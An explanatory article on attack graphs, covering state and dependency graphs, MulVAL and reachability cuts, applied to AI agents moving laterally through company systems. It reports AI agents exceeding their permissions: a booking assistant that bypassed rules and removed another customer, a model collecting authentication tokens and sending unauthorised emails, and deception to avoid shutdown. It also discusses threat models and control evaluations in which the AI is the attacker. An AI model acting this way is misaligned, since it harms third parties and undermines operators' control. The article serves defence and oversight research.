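# Attack graphs and the lateral movement of misaligned AI agents

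## AI agents inside company systems

An attack graph is a formal map of the steps someone could take to get from one part of a computer network to another. Security engineers draw these graphs to work out which machines and accounts an intruder could gain control of, and which routes to close first. They usually assume the intruder is a person who has broken in from outside. Companies now also run AI systems on their own networks, under accounts the companies created for them, and these systems sometimes do things that nobody at the company wanted.

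An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a code repository or a cloud service. Its output goes to a program that carries it out, whereas a chatbot's output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. The program runs the command, edits the file or sends the email, then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. This loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their ability to decide and act towards complex goals with little human supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government agencies from five countries, gives a similar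 account. It adds that agents can accomplish objectives that nobody has fully specified, and that some can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

### What an agent can touch

The simplest office agents manage calendars, draft policy documents and recommend decisions. Booth and colleagues point out that even these need access to several data sources at once. Agents that analyse security alerts see more sensitive material. Agents that write and release software probably have the widest access, because their work involves most of a company's technical systems.

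A coding agent starts in the code repository, which holds a company's source code and the history of every change to it. A build system then turns that code into working software, tests it and often installs it on live servers. Those servers are typically in a cloud account, where the company rents machines, storage and databases. The agent may also read internal documents, chat channels and email to understand what it should build. An agent that can only read code has much less power than one that can change it, and an agent that can only propose changes has less power than one that can merge them into the official version.

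One connected agent can give access to much of this at once. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at the security startup Hacktron got into an OpenAI employee's environment for Codex, the company's coding agent. From there they could reach OpenAI's internal monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects without the isolation that separate repositories give. They proposed one harmless change and stopped. The researchers wrote that they could in theory also have reached Slack and email, because people connect other services to Codex and ChatGPT. The attackers were people, but the access they described came from what employees had connected to their AI tools.

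AI developers give their own models even more access. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), models inside these companies often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluation pipelines, security controls and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic gave one instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase so that it could review a risk report (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Such access goes well beyond the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which tell organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

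### Credentials and service accounts

An agent gets into these systems as other software does, by presenting a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is asking. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise last month's sales. The model writes a request for a spreadsheet, and the program around the model attaches a token and sends the request to the file store. The file store looks up which account the token belongs to and what that account may do, then returns the file or refuses. It doesn't check the reason for the request, so it would have returned the same spreadsheet if the model had drifted off its task and asked for it for some other purpose.

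Sometimes an agent uses an employee's account. The employee signs in and agrees to let the agent act on their behalf, and the agent receives a token with some or all of the employee's rights. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, uses OAuth, an established standard for issuing such tokens. A log may then attribute the agent's actions to the employee, and Booth and colleagues want companies to be able to distinguish the employee's actions from the agent's.

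Other agents run under a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. Service accounts are much older than AI agents. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives the example of one that runs backups. It describes the wider class of "non-human identities" as credentials issued to software so that the software can use a company's resources without a person present. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies recommends that every agent have its own identity and keys. It warns that attackers can steal keys that companies leave unchanged for long periods, share among several agents or protect badly.

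Available figures suggest that many companies fall short of this. *99% of repository access tokens never expire* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a security vendor's data. A token that never expires keeps working until somebody cancels it, even long after the task it was made for. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed more than 500 security professionals and found that 74% of organisations were using AI agents or automations that need credentials. That figure includes plain scripts as well as language models, so it overstates the spread of agents by an unknown amount. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* covers the same survey, but its headline is wrong. In the survey, 76% of organisations reported some growth in non-human identities (NHIs), not growth of 76%.

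Carelessness explains only part of the problem. Security engineers follow a rule of "least privilege", under which an account has only the rights its task requires. An administrator can list those rights for a backup program that does the same thing every night. But an agent told to "find out why the website is slow" might need the server logs, the database, the recent code changes or something nobody thought of. Booth and colleagues put to the industry the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict in advance. NIST has since published a summary of the replies and is still collecting feedback, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the page's current term for AI).

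### Privilege, lateral movement and privilege escalation

A privilege is a right to read, change or run something on a system. NIST's glossary entry *privilege* adds that an authority defines these rights and writes them into policy or rules. An accounts clerk, for example, may have the privilege of reading supplier invoices but not of approving payments. AI agents often have more privileges than their jobs require. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

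Lateral movement means going from one machine, account or service to another after gaining access to the first. For example, a temporary worker whose login opens only the shared calendar might find the password to the finance team's folder in an old meeting invitation and use it to open the folder. The worker needs no software flaw, because the password is genuine. *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a public knowledge base from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, notes that attackers may install their own tools or use legitimate credentials with tools already on the system, and that the second method can be harder to notice.

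Privilege escalation means gaining rights beyond those one was given. For example, an employee who may submit expense claims discovers that the form also lets claimants mark their own claims as approved, and does so. The employee is still in the same system under the same name, but now has a power that the company meant to reserve for managers. MITRE explains that outside attackers can often enter and explore a network with ordinary access but need higher permissions to reach their objective. Privilege escalation and lateral movement often happen together, as when the temporary worker moved into the finance folder and gained the rights that go with it.

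An agent can do damage without making either move. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company gives an agent that installs software updates broad rights to write files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow that. The agent gains no new rights. It had excessive rights from the first day, and these are part of what security analysts call the starting position, meaning the accounts, machines and rights the attacker is assumed to hold at the outset.

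### What "misaligned" says about intent

A misaligned agent pursues something its developers and operators did not want. It may have no plan and no malice toward the company, but the term also covers agents that deliberately deceive people.

AI agents can take unapproved actions even during ordinary tasks. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user got the booking but had not approved any of these actions. The agency filed the case under "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". Its earlier guidance gives a business example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches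 off security updates because they require a restart.

According to NDTV, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal pilot use and, in rare instances, had sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. The company put the overall risk from the model at "very low but not negligible". The tokens matter most to network defenders because intruders also collect credentials before moving laterally. In this case, the model seems to have collected them out of eagerness to complete its tasks.

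Delaney and colleagues define misbehavior more narrowly, as a model intentionally pursuing goals contrary to its developer's intentions. They exclude bugs and failures of ability, such as wrong code on a task that was too hard. This definition is useful but not easy to apply from outside. The system's log might contain the same line whether an agent deleted a database by mistake, because it confused two names, or deliberately, to make a test pass.

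McDaniel (2026) argues in *AI Insider Threat* that official definitions of an insider threat depend on access, not intent, citing the wording of two US agencies and the CERT research centre. (McDaniel writes for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, but the argument doesn't depend on the product.) An employee who sends the customer list to the wrong address has caused a leak, whatever they intended. Similarly, a network route from the calendar to the finance folder is open to a hostile agent and an over-eager one alike. Intent does affect what the agent does with the route and whether it tries to hide. The Australian Signals Directorate notes in its guidance that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down. Defenders who assume an agent will only make honest mistakes will be poorly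 prepared for such deception.

### Threat models and control evaluations

A threat model sets out who might attack, from where, with what abilities and after what. RFC 3552, an internet standards document from 2003, defines it by the abilities an attacker is assumed to have against a given resource. *definitions?* (2019), a message to a standards mailing list, quotes this definition. Without such assumptions, nobody can say whether a network is secure, because a defence that stops one attacker may not stop a more skilled one. The table shows how much the answers can differ for the same company.

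| | Outside intruder | Dishonest employee | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A criminal group | A contractor with a grudge | A coding agent the company deployed |
| From where | The public internet | An office laptop with a valid login | A service account with access to the repository and build system |
| With what abilities | Deceptive emails, known software flaws | Knowledge of the office, colleagues' trust | Fast work in code, at any hour, in many copies if the company runs them |
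| After what | Customer data to sell | Revenge or money | Possibly only a finished task, possibly something its developers never intended |

A threat model's omissions can matter more than its contents. RFC 3552 gave the attacker nearly complete control of the channel between two computers, but assumed that the computers themselves had not been compromised. IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* quotes the reason, that protection is "extraordinarily difficult" once one of them has been. The assumption was sensible for protocols that connect strangers over an open network. But a misaligned agent runs at one end of the channel, already past the login page, and the encryption that keeps outsiders from reading the traffic doesn't stop the agent from reading it.

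Some AI developers have begun to write threat models in which their own product is the attacker. Anthropic, in a risk report under its safety policy, starts from an AI model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization", where affordances are the actions open to the model. Delaney and colleagues propose that every leading developer report on such risks in terms borrowed from criminal investigation: whether the model has the means to cause harm, whether it has a motive, and whether its permissions and the company's monitoring give it an opportunity. They expect arguments based on lack of means to become weaker as models improve. They consider arguments based on lack of opportunity strongest when someone regularly tries to break them.

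A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the model were trying to cause harm. Testers give a model a harmful objective, or train it to have one, and measure how often it gets past the monitoring and access limits.

An attack graph models an attacker's opportunity by working out what can be reached from a given starting position. The method was developed for human intruders, who had to gain their initial access themselves. A company gives an AI agent that access, along with credentials and instructions. This difference has mattered in practice since July 2026, when OpenAI caused what *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) describes as an accidental intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. The difference also raises the question of whether attack graphs can describe an attacker that the company itself installed.

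## What an attack graph is and how one is built

A vulnerability scanner checks a machine against a list of known weaknesses and reports any it finds. The report doesn't show whether an intruder could combine minor weaknesses on different machines to do serious harm. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler proposed using an attack graph to find out, an idea they credited to their colleague Fred Cohen. Each arrow in their graph stood for a single action, and a route along several arrows stood for an attack on a particular network.

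Researchers now use the term "attack graph" for two structures. A state graph has a node for each state the whole network could be in. A dependency graph has a node for each fact about the network and one for each step an attacker could take. Both can describe the same attack, but a state graph can have millions of arrows for a network of ten machines.

### State graphs

The temporary worker found a password in an old meeting invitation and used it to get into the finance team's folder. Three yes-or-no facts describe the worker's progress: whether the worker can read the calendar, knows the password and can open the folder. A state is one complete set of answers. The worker starts at "yes, no, no". Finding the password leads to "yes, yes, no", and using it leads to "yes, yes, yes". The state graph has a node for each of these three states and an arrow for each of the two steps.

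Oleg Sheyner and colleagues gave the standard definition of an attack graph in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. An attack graph is a tuple G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is the set of states. The transition relation τ ⊆ S × S contains each pair of states where a single action leads from the first to the second. S₀ is the set of initial states, and Sₛ is the set of success states, in which the intruder has achieved the goal. An attack is a sequence of states that begins in S₀, follows τ at every step and ends in Sₛ.

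Because each state covers the whole network, it can include facts that change back and forth, such as whether a service is running. Sheyner and colleagues included whether an intrusion detection system, which watches for signs of attack, had raised an alarm. They could then search for only the routes on which the intruder went undetected.

### Dependency graphs

In a dependency graph, arrows run from the facts a step requires to that step, and from the step to the facts it yields. The worker's first step, finding the password, requires that the worker can read the calendar and that the password is in an invitation. It yields the fact that the worker knows the password. Opening the folder requires that fact and a connection from the worker's computer to the folder, and it yields access to the finance files.

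Let C be the set of facts (or "conditions") and E the set of steps (or "exploits"). The graph's nodes are C ∪ E. Its arrows form two relations, "requires" ⊆ C × E and "yields" ⊆ E × C, so no arrow joins two facts or two steps. A step can be taken only when all the facts it requires hold, but any one of the steps that yield a fact is enough to establish it. If someone had also pasted the finance password into a shared document, the graph would gain a second step leading to the same fact, and removing the meeting invitation would no longer keep the worker out.

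The state graph is larger because it needs a node for every combination of steps the attacker might have taken. If an attacker can take n steps in any order and none affects the others, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the state graph needs 2ⁿ nodes. If each step also requires one fact of its own and yields one new fact, the dependency graph needs only 3n nodes, one for each step and each fact.

| Independent steps | Nodes in the state graph | Possible orders of the steps | Nodes in the dependency graph |
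|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 30 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 60 |

Real steps often depend on one another, which rules out many of the combinations. Sheyner and colleagues needed 91 yes-or-no variables to describe their first small network, so it had 2⁹¹ conceivable states, but only 101 of these could occur. Even so, the number of states that can occur still grows exponentially as networks get larger. A dependency graph avoids this problem because a typical fact concerns one machine or a pair of machines, so the number of such facts grows roughly with the square of the number of machines.

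*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) says that a state graph illustrates "how the attack can happen" and a dependency graph illustrates "why the attack can happen". A dependency graph is usually more useful to an administrator, who can follow the arrows back from a stolen file to the settings that exposed it. To find those settings in a state graph, the administrator would have to compare long lists of variables between nodes.

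### Attack trees and the ATT&CK catalogue

An attack tree starts from one goal and breaks it into subgoals. The security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the best-known version in 1999. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) describes two basic kinds of branching in attack trees. The attacker needs only one of the subgoals at an OR node, but all of them at an AND node. For example, someone who wants to read a payroll file could either gain access to a payroll clerk's account or get both a backup copy of the file and its decryption key. Some versions also specify the order of the subgoals.

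An analyst can draw such a tree without any data about a network and can include physical or human steps, such as bribing a cleaner. The tree has one goal and no loops, whereas an attack graph can have several goals and can show an intruder returning to a machine with more rights than before. Ou and colleagues nonetheless describe their dependency graph as a special case of Schneier's tree, with cross links where two branches rely on the same subgoal.

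ATT&CK, the MITRE knowledge base whose entry on lateral movement was cited earlier, catalogues techniques that attackers have used and gives advice on detecting and preventing each one. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) calls it the de facto standard for classifying cyber threats, and matches the rules of an attack-graph program to its techniques to see which kinds of attack the program covers. But ATT&CK doesn't describe any particular company's network. To find out whether somebody could get from the reception desk's computer to the payroll server in one office, an analyst needs to know that office's machines, accounts and connections.

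### From whiteboards to model checking

People drew the early attack graphs by hand. Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* reproduces one that filled a whiteboard from floor to ceiling, drawn by a "red team" (people who attack a system to test it) at Sandia National Laboratories. In a 2002 paper, Sheyner and colleagues considered drawing them by hand impractical beyond about a hundred nodes.

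Phillips and Swiler wanted a program to build the graph from three inputs. Attack templates describe generic steps and the conditions each one requires. A configuration file lists the machines, their software and the connections between them. An attacker profile records the attacker's skills, tools and physical access. The program can start from a goal, such as an ordinary user's access to one machine, and look for every template that ends there. It then fills in the machines and accounts that meet the template's conditions and treats each result as a new goal, until it reaches something the attacker has from the start.

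Phillips and Swiler intended the method for attacks from inside a network as well as from outside, and the analyst must specify the attacker's starting position in the attacker profile. In 1998 the system was mostly a design, and they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size, even from 10 or 20 templates. They also warned that a file describing the whole network, together with a library of ways to attack it, would be valuable to a real attacker.

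Sheyner and colleagues used a model checker, a kind of program engineers had developed to find faults in circuits and communication protocols. It takes a description of a system and a property that should always hold, then searches for a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that breaks the property. They wrote the property as AG(¬unsafe), which means that the network can never enter an unsafe state. An unsafe state might be one in which the intruder has full control of the database server. A standard model checker stops after finding one counterexample, so they modified theirs to return all of them, and together these form the attack graph.

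They proved that this graph is exhaustive, meaning that it contains every attack possible in the model, and succinct, meaning that every state in it belongs to some attack. These guarantees apply to the model, not the network, so if the analyst left out a step, the graph lacks every attack that depends on it, even though the proof is still valid.

The method slowed sharply as networks grew. According to the paper that Longstaff and Wing reprinted, the first example, with two target machines and four kinds of step, took about five seconds. With two more machines, four more kinds of step and some new weaknesses, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows and took two hours. Model checking took only five minutes of that. Most of the delay came from the researchers' own code for building the graph, which they expected to improve. But better code would not have kept the graph small. When Ou and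 colleagues ran the same toolkit on ten machines with five flaws each, it produced about 10 million arrows in roughly 15 minutes.

Some researchers have kept the state graph and used more computing power to explore many states in parallel. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025) describes this as one of two main approaches to the problem. The other is to simplify the graph.

### Monotonicity

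Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed such a simplification in 2002, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*. They assumed monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses a right already gained and, more generally, that no step removes something another step requires.

With this assumption, a program can keep one list of everything the attacker has obtained. When the attacker meets a step's requirements, the program adds whatever the step yields, and it never deletes anything. Every order of steps ends with the same list, so the program doesn't need a separate branch for each order. It also never has to back up and try a different choice. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* identifies this backtracking as one cause of the explosion in state graphs. The process must end because the network has a finite number of facts and the program adds each one only once.

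Ammann and colleagues proved that the computation time grows at most in proportion to |A|² · |E|, where |A| is the number of facts and |E| the number of steps. This bound is polynomial but can still be large. Ou and colleagues estimated that both numbers grow with the square of the number of machines, N, which gives a bound proportional to N⁶. Doubling the network could then multiply the work by 64, although they considered the estimate very conservative. When Lippmann and Ingols published *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* in 2005, they knew of no research algorithm with a better bound. Ammann and colleagues had demonstrated their algorithm by hand on an invented network of three machines.

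The assumption is often false. Suppose an intruder crashes the mail server to distract the staff, and the only route to the payroll system goes through that server. The crash closes that route, but a monotone graph still contains it. This error makes the network look less safe than it is, which a cautious administrator may accept. Lippmann and Ingols point out that monotone methods can't represent attacks that make a service unavailable, and that the graph may not preserve changes made along the way, such as a new password. This makes the graph less useful to investigators reconstructing a past attack.

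Many programs take a related shortcut, treating the connections between machines as fixed before they build the graph, which can make the network look safer than it is. An intruder who gains control of a firewall could open new connections, and Lippmann and Ingols note that the graph would miss the resulting attacks.

Defenders also take rights away by cancelling tokens, closing accounts and restoring machines from backups. Sheyner and Wing thought these actions were worth modelling but left them out of their example for simplicity. A state graph can include them, but in a monotone graph a stolen token stays valid forever.

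Ou and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that nearly every attack, monotone or not, has its root cause in the network's configuration. An analyst who ignores the low-level details of an attack can usually describe it in monotone terms. The argument is good for judging whether an intruder could ever reach the payroll system, but much weaker for judging whether the intruder could get there before the administrators respond, because that depends on the order and timing of events.

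Other researchers have tried to keep some of what monotonicity discards. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* presents a method meant to handle more situations than monotone methods and larger networks than model checkers. It represents attacks as rules for changing the network's state. Another idea, which Lippmann and Ingols credit to a 2004 paper by Dawkins and Hale, is to record at each node only what has changed since the previous node. This saves memory, but Dawkins and Hale's program still built the full graph first, and they had tried it on only four machines.

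### MulVAL and logic rules

MulVAL, short for "multihost, multistage vulnerability analysis", is a program that derives attacks by logical deduction. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, list six inputs:

- advisories, which identify the known flaws present on each machine;
- the configuration of each machine, including its software and services;
- the configuration of the network, meaning which machines may connect to which;
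- the users and their accounts;
- the interaction rules, which describe how attacks work in general;
- the security policy, which states who may read or change which data.

Scanners and public databases supply most of the information about flaws and machines, while an administrator writes the policy and records who owns each account. All of this is expressed in Datalog, a simple logic language in which every statement is either a fact or a rule for deriving new facts from existing ones.

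One rule covers movement from machine to machine. In words: if an attacker can run programs on one machine, and the network allows that machine to connect to a second one through some protocol and port, then the attacker can connect to the second machine in the same way. (A port is a numbered entry point for a service.) In Datalog, the rule is:

`netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port) :- execCode(P, H1, Priv), hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).`

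":-" means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". P is the attacker, H1 and H2 are the machines, and Priv is the attacker's privilege level on H1. The label "hacl" marks an entry in the list of permitted connections. In ordinary logical notation, the rule is execCode(P, H1, Priv) ∧ hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port) ⇒ netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port), for all values of the variables.

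A connection to the second machine doesn't give control of it, so another rule has to establish control, for instance from a flaw in a service running there. The program can then apply the movement rule again from the second machine, and it continues until it can derive nothing new. Every successful application of a rule becomes a step in the dependency graph. No rule is specific to one machine or flaw, so the original version needed only 24. When someone discovers another flaw of a familiar kind, the analyst adds a fact without changing the rules.

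Many of the 2005 rules also required the condition `malicious(Attacker)`, so MulVAL analyzed attacks only by users whom the administrator had identified as possibly hostile. Ou and colleagues tried the program on part of a real network with 700 users, where the only person identified this way was an outsider on the internet. The analysis showed that the outsider could use a flaw in the workstations to access users' files, and the administrators fixed the flaw.

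The administrators left three other flaws in place on the same workstations. Only account holders could exploit them, the administrators trusted every account holder, and fixing the flaws would have meant restarting machines that ran for months at a time. The decision was sensible under those assumptions. It would be harder to justify if an AI agent held one of the accounts, because MulVAL would have treated the agent as a trusted user unless someone had marked it as potentially malicious.

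The program reasoned quickly on simulated networks, taking 0.22 seconds for 200 machines, 0.75 for 400, 3.85 for 1,000 and 15.8 for 2,000. Doubling the network from 1,000 machines to 2,000 roughly quadrupled the time, which is consistent with the time growing with the square of the network's size. These figures exclude the scanning, which took almost four minutes on a typical machine but can run on all the machines at once.

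The movement rule considers every possible pair of machines H1 and H2, and no other rule has to consider more combinations. In their 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues proved that the number of derivations and the size of the finished graph therefore grow at most in proportion to N², where N is the number of machines. They generated complete graphs for 1,000 machines on an ordinary PC. In the hardest case, where every machine could connect to every other, the time grew somewhat faster than N² because lookups in large tables became slower, and the graph almost filled the PC's one gigabyte of memory.

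They also ran MulVAL and Sheyner's toolkit on equivalent data. The toolkit's running time grew exponentially, while MulVAL's was barely visible on the same chart. The toolkit ran on a weaker computer, which exaggerates the gap in seconds but wouldn't turn polynomial growth into exponential growth.

A compact graph can still contain an enormous number of routes. The first version of MulVAL listed each route separately, and Ou and colleagues report that this caused an exponential explosion on a real network of only 20 machines. Rules can also form loops. Full control of a machine lets an attacker change its files, and changing the right files can give full control, so the graph may show each fact as the reason for the other. Ou and colleagues described a method for removing these loops but left it for future work.

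Other programs also do without the state graph. Tayouri and colleagues list the growth rate of MulVAL as between N² and N³, and that of Topological Vulnerability Analysis, a dependency-graph tool from George Mason University, as N³. NetSPA, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grows more slowly, at N log N. It groups routes that rely on the same credentials or connections. Its graphs are hard to read because they contain many loops.

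MulVAL has lasted the longest as a common standard. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026), which deals with water treatment plants, still describes it as a reference point for automated analysis. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) uses it to guide language models through practice hacking challenges. MulVAL's reasoning took a median of 2.7 seconds, out of 24.9 seconds for the whole process. Most of the rest was spent scanning the target and turning the results into facts.

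### Missing steps

A program that builds attack graphs can combine known steps into a sequence that nobody had thought of, as Phillips and Swiler hoped, but it can't invent a new kind of step. MulVAL can test what would happen if a piece of software had an undiscovered flaw, but only if the flaw has one of the effects described in MulVAL's rules.

MulVAL's original rules covered a limited set of attacks. By February 2022, a survey by Tayouri and colleagues had found 938 academic publications that mentioned MulVAL, only 38 of which added new rules. Until the survey collected these rules, anyone who wanted all of them had to search hundreds of papers, so many users were presumably running the program with far fewer rules than existed.

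In 2005 MulVAL could analyze 169 of 202 reported flaws in Red Hat Linux, or 84%. The rest included flaws that let someone read or alter information without gaining control of anything, which would matter to a company worried about leaks. The figure also leaves out attack routes that use software working as intended, such as a file server that trusts the wrong machine. Ou and colleagues learned from system administrators that shared file systems had contributed to many intrusions, and they wrote rules for them. They expected to need rules for the normal behaviour of only a small number of programs. That was plausible for a Linux network in 2005, but an agent connected to email, chat, code and cloud services has many more legitimate functions to model.

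Writing down what each attack step requires and yields is slow. Lippmann and Ingols cite a 2003 thesis by Bilar in which it took between 10 minutes and two hours per flaw. They also found a mistake in a published graph. The attacker had to copy a tool onto a web server, and the graph included only one program for doing so, so the recommended way to protect the machine behind the server was to remove that program. Lippmann and Ingols pointed out that this would not have protected that machine, because an intruder who controls a server has many other ways to copy a file.

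Their remedy was to put less detail into the graph. An analyst can assume, without listing the methods, that anyone who controls a machine can bring tools to it and attack from there. This produces some false alarms, which a person can check by hand. It is also useful for modeling attackers whose abilities are hard to predict, since the analyst no longer has to guess which method they will choose.

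Missing steps are hard to notice because the program still produces a graph. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* reports that the program generated a graph for every challenge in the tests with language models. But one challenge required two kinds of attack on web traffic that the rules didn't describe in enough detail. A user who checked only whether the program produced a graph would have counted that challenge as a success.

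Konsta and colleagues reviewed 20 papers on generating attack trees and graphs automatically. Some methods translate a description of the system directly into a model of attacks, some first analyse the system for broken security properties, and others match it against a collection of known flaws. They found that the field generally lacks reproducible results and openly available tools, so outside researchers often can't check the results for themselves.

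Rules also go out of date. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) criticises earlier work for computing its rules once, from a snapshot of the network and the flaws known at the time. Its design updates the rules whenever either changes. Without such updates, the graph will omit any route that depends on a flaw disclosed after the rules were computed.

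## Reachability: what can be reached from a starting position

An administrator can use an attack graph to check whether an attacker who starts from a given position could get to a given target. The target is reachable if some sequence of allowed steps leads to it from that position. Network engineers also use "reachable" more narrowly, for a machine that another machine can send messages to. An administrator who confuses the two senses can badly misjudge how exposed a network is.

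### Network access and rights

Network reachability depends on the cables, the routing and the firewalls. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, write it as a relation R(h₁, h₂, p), which holds when machine h₁ can connect to machine h₂ on port p. They separately record the intruder's privilege on each machine, which can be none, an ordinary user's rights or full control. Reachability of rights concerns these privileges. A right on the target is reachable if a chain of steps, some permitted and some relying on a fault, leads to it from the attacker's current rights.

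The example network in Jha and colleagues' paper shows the difference between being able to connect to a machine and controlling it. Two target machines sit behind a firewall that blocks nothing. The intruder starts with full control of one computer on the internet and wants full control of the target that runs a database. The intruder can connect to the database machine from the outset but has no rights there. One attack takes four steps: the intruder gains control of the other target, makes the database machine trust logins from elsewhere, logs in to it from the other target, and turns an ordinary user's rights into full control. Regular users log in legitimately too, but Jha and colleagues count the login as an attack step because of what the intruder gains from it.

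The intruder goes through the first machine to avoid an alarm, because the monitoring system watches traffic between the internet and the two targets but not traffic between the targets. An administrator with only a list of permitted connections would know that outsiders can connect to the database machine, but not whether they can control it.

The same list can also make a target look safer than it is. Suppose the firewall stops the reception desk's computer from connecting to the payroll server, but both can exchange messages with a print server. An attacker who gains control of the print server can use it to reach the payroll server. A transitive path is a route like this one, which leads to a target through intermediate systems where no direct connection exists. The attacker needs rights on the print server as well as a connection to it.

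Transitive paths can also run through accounts on a single machine. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a kind of "indirect" access in which one user reads a file through a second user who is allowed to read it. The rule for this gives the first user permission to read the file and then immediately removes that permission. An administrator who compared the permissions before and after would find no difference, even though the first user could read the file in between.

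Working out which machines can connect to which is difficult on a large network. Lippmann and Ingols named this as a limitation of attack-graph research in 2005, because the computation takes time and the model may not match the real network. Wachter judged in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (2023) that the issues they raised were still partly unresolved.

### Computing what an attacker can reach

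Under monotonicity, a program only has to keep one growing list of the facts the attacker holds. The textbook method extends that list in rounds. In symbols, let X be a set of facts and define

F(X) = X ∪ {y : some step yields y, and X contains everything that step requires}.

The program starts with X₀, the attacker's starting position, and computes X₁ = F(X₀), X₂ = F(X₁) and so on until two consecutive sets are the same. The final set is a fixed point of F, which means that applying F to it again doesn't change it.

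Take a network with four facts, S, M, K and T, and four steps. The attacker holds S and wants T.

| Step | Requires | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| a | S | M |
| d | S | K |
| b | M | T |
| c | M and K | T |

S could be a login on an office laptop, M control of a file server, K a decryption key and T the payroll records. Step b would be a direct route from the file server to the records. Step c would be opening an encrypted backup of them, which requires both the server and the key.

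| Round | Steps that become possible | Facts held at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | {S} |
| 1 | a and d | {S, M, K} |
| 2 | b and c | {S, M, K, T} |
| 3 | none | {S, M, K, T} |

T is reachable. A program that counts how many requirements each step still lacks can finish in time proportional to the size of the graph.

The rounds don't measure time. The answer would be the same whether step a took a second or a year, and it doesn't depend on how difficult the steps are, although analysts can attach probabilities to them.

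Working forward from the starting position also turns up facts that don't help the attacker. A program can remove these by also working backward from the target. Jha and colleagues do this for state graphs by finding every state the network could get into, then keeping only those from which the intruder can still reach the goal.

### Cuts

A cut is a set of steps whose removal leaves no path to the target. An administrator might remove a step by fixing a flaw, closing a connection or withdrawing a privilege. To test a proposed cut, the program deletes its steps and reruns the calculation.

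| Steps removed | Facts the attacker ends with | Is T protected? |
|---|---|---|
| a | {S, K} | Yes |
| b | {S, M, K, T} | No |
| b and c | {S, M, K} | Yes |

Removing a protects T because b and c both require M. Removing only b does not protect T, because the attacker can still obtain M and K and then use c. Removing both b and c protects T because no other step yields it, but the attacker still gains control of the file server, which may itself be a serious problem.

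Under a general rule given by Jha and colleagues, a cut must share at least one step with every successful attack. Ignoring unnecessary steps, the example has two attacks, {a, b} and {a, d, c}. Step a belongs to both, so removing it is enough to stop them. Step b belongs only to the first, so a defender who removes b instead must also remove c or d.

In the example network, the intruder can't reach the database without three of the four kinds of step, so removing any one of these would protect it. One is ordinary remote login, which the company may not be able to give up. Removing the fourth kind, which gives the intruder control of the first machine, wouldn't protect the database, but the intruder could no longer reach it without setting off the alarm.

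Checking a proposed cut takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but finding the smallest cut can take far longer, depending on what the steps require.

Finding the smallest set of steps to remove to protect a target is easy when each step has one requirement and the defender removes steps one at a time. An attack is then a route along the graph's arrows. If an analyst finds five routes to the target with no step in common, the defender must remove at least five steps, one from each route. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, five removals are also enough if there is no larger set of such routes. Standard programs can find which steps to remove in polynomial time.

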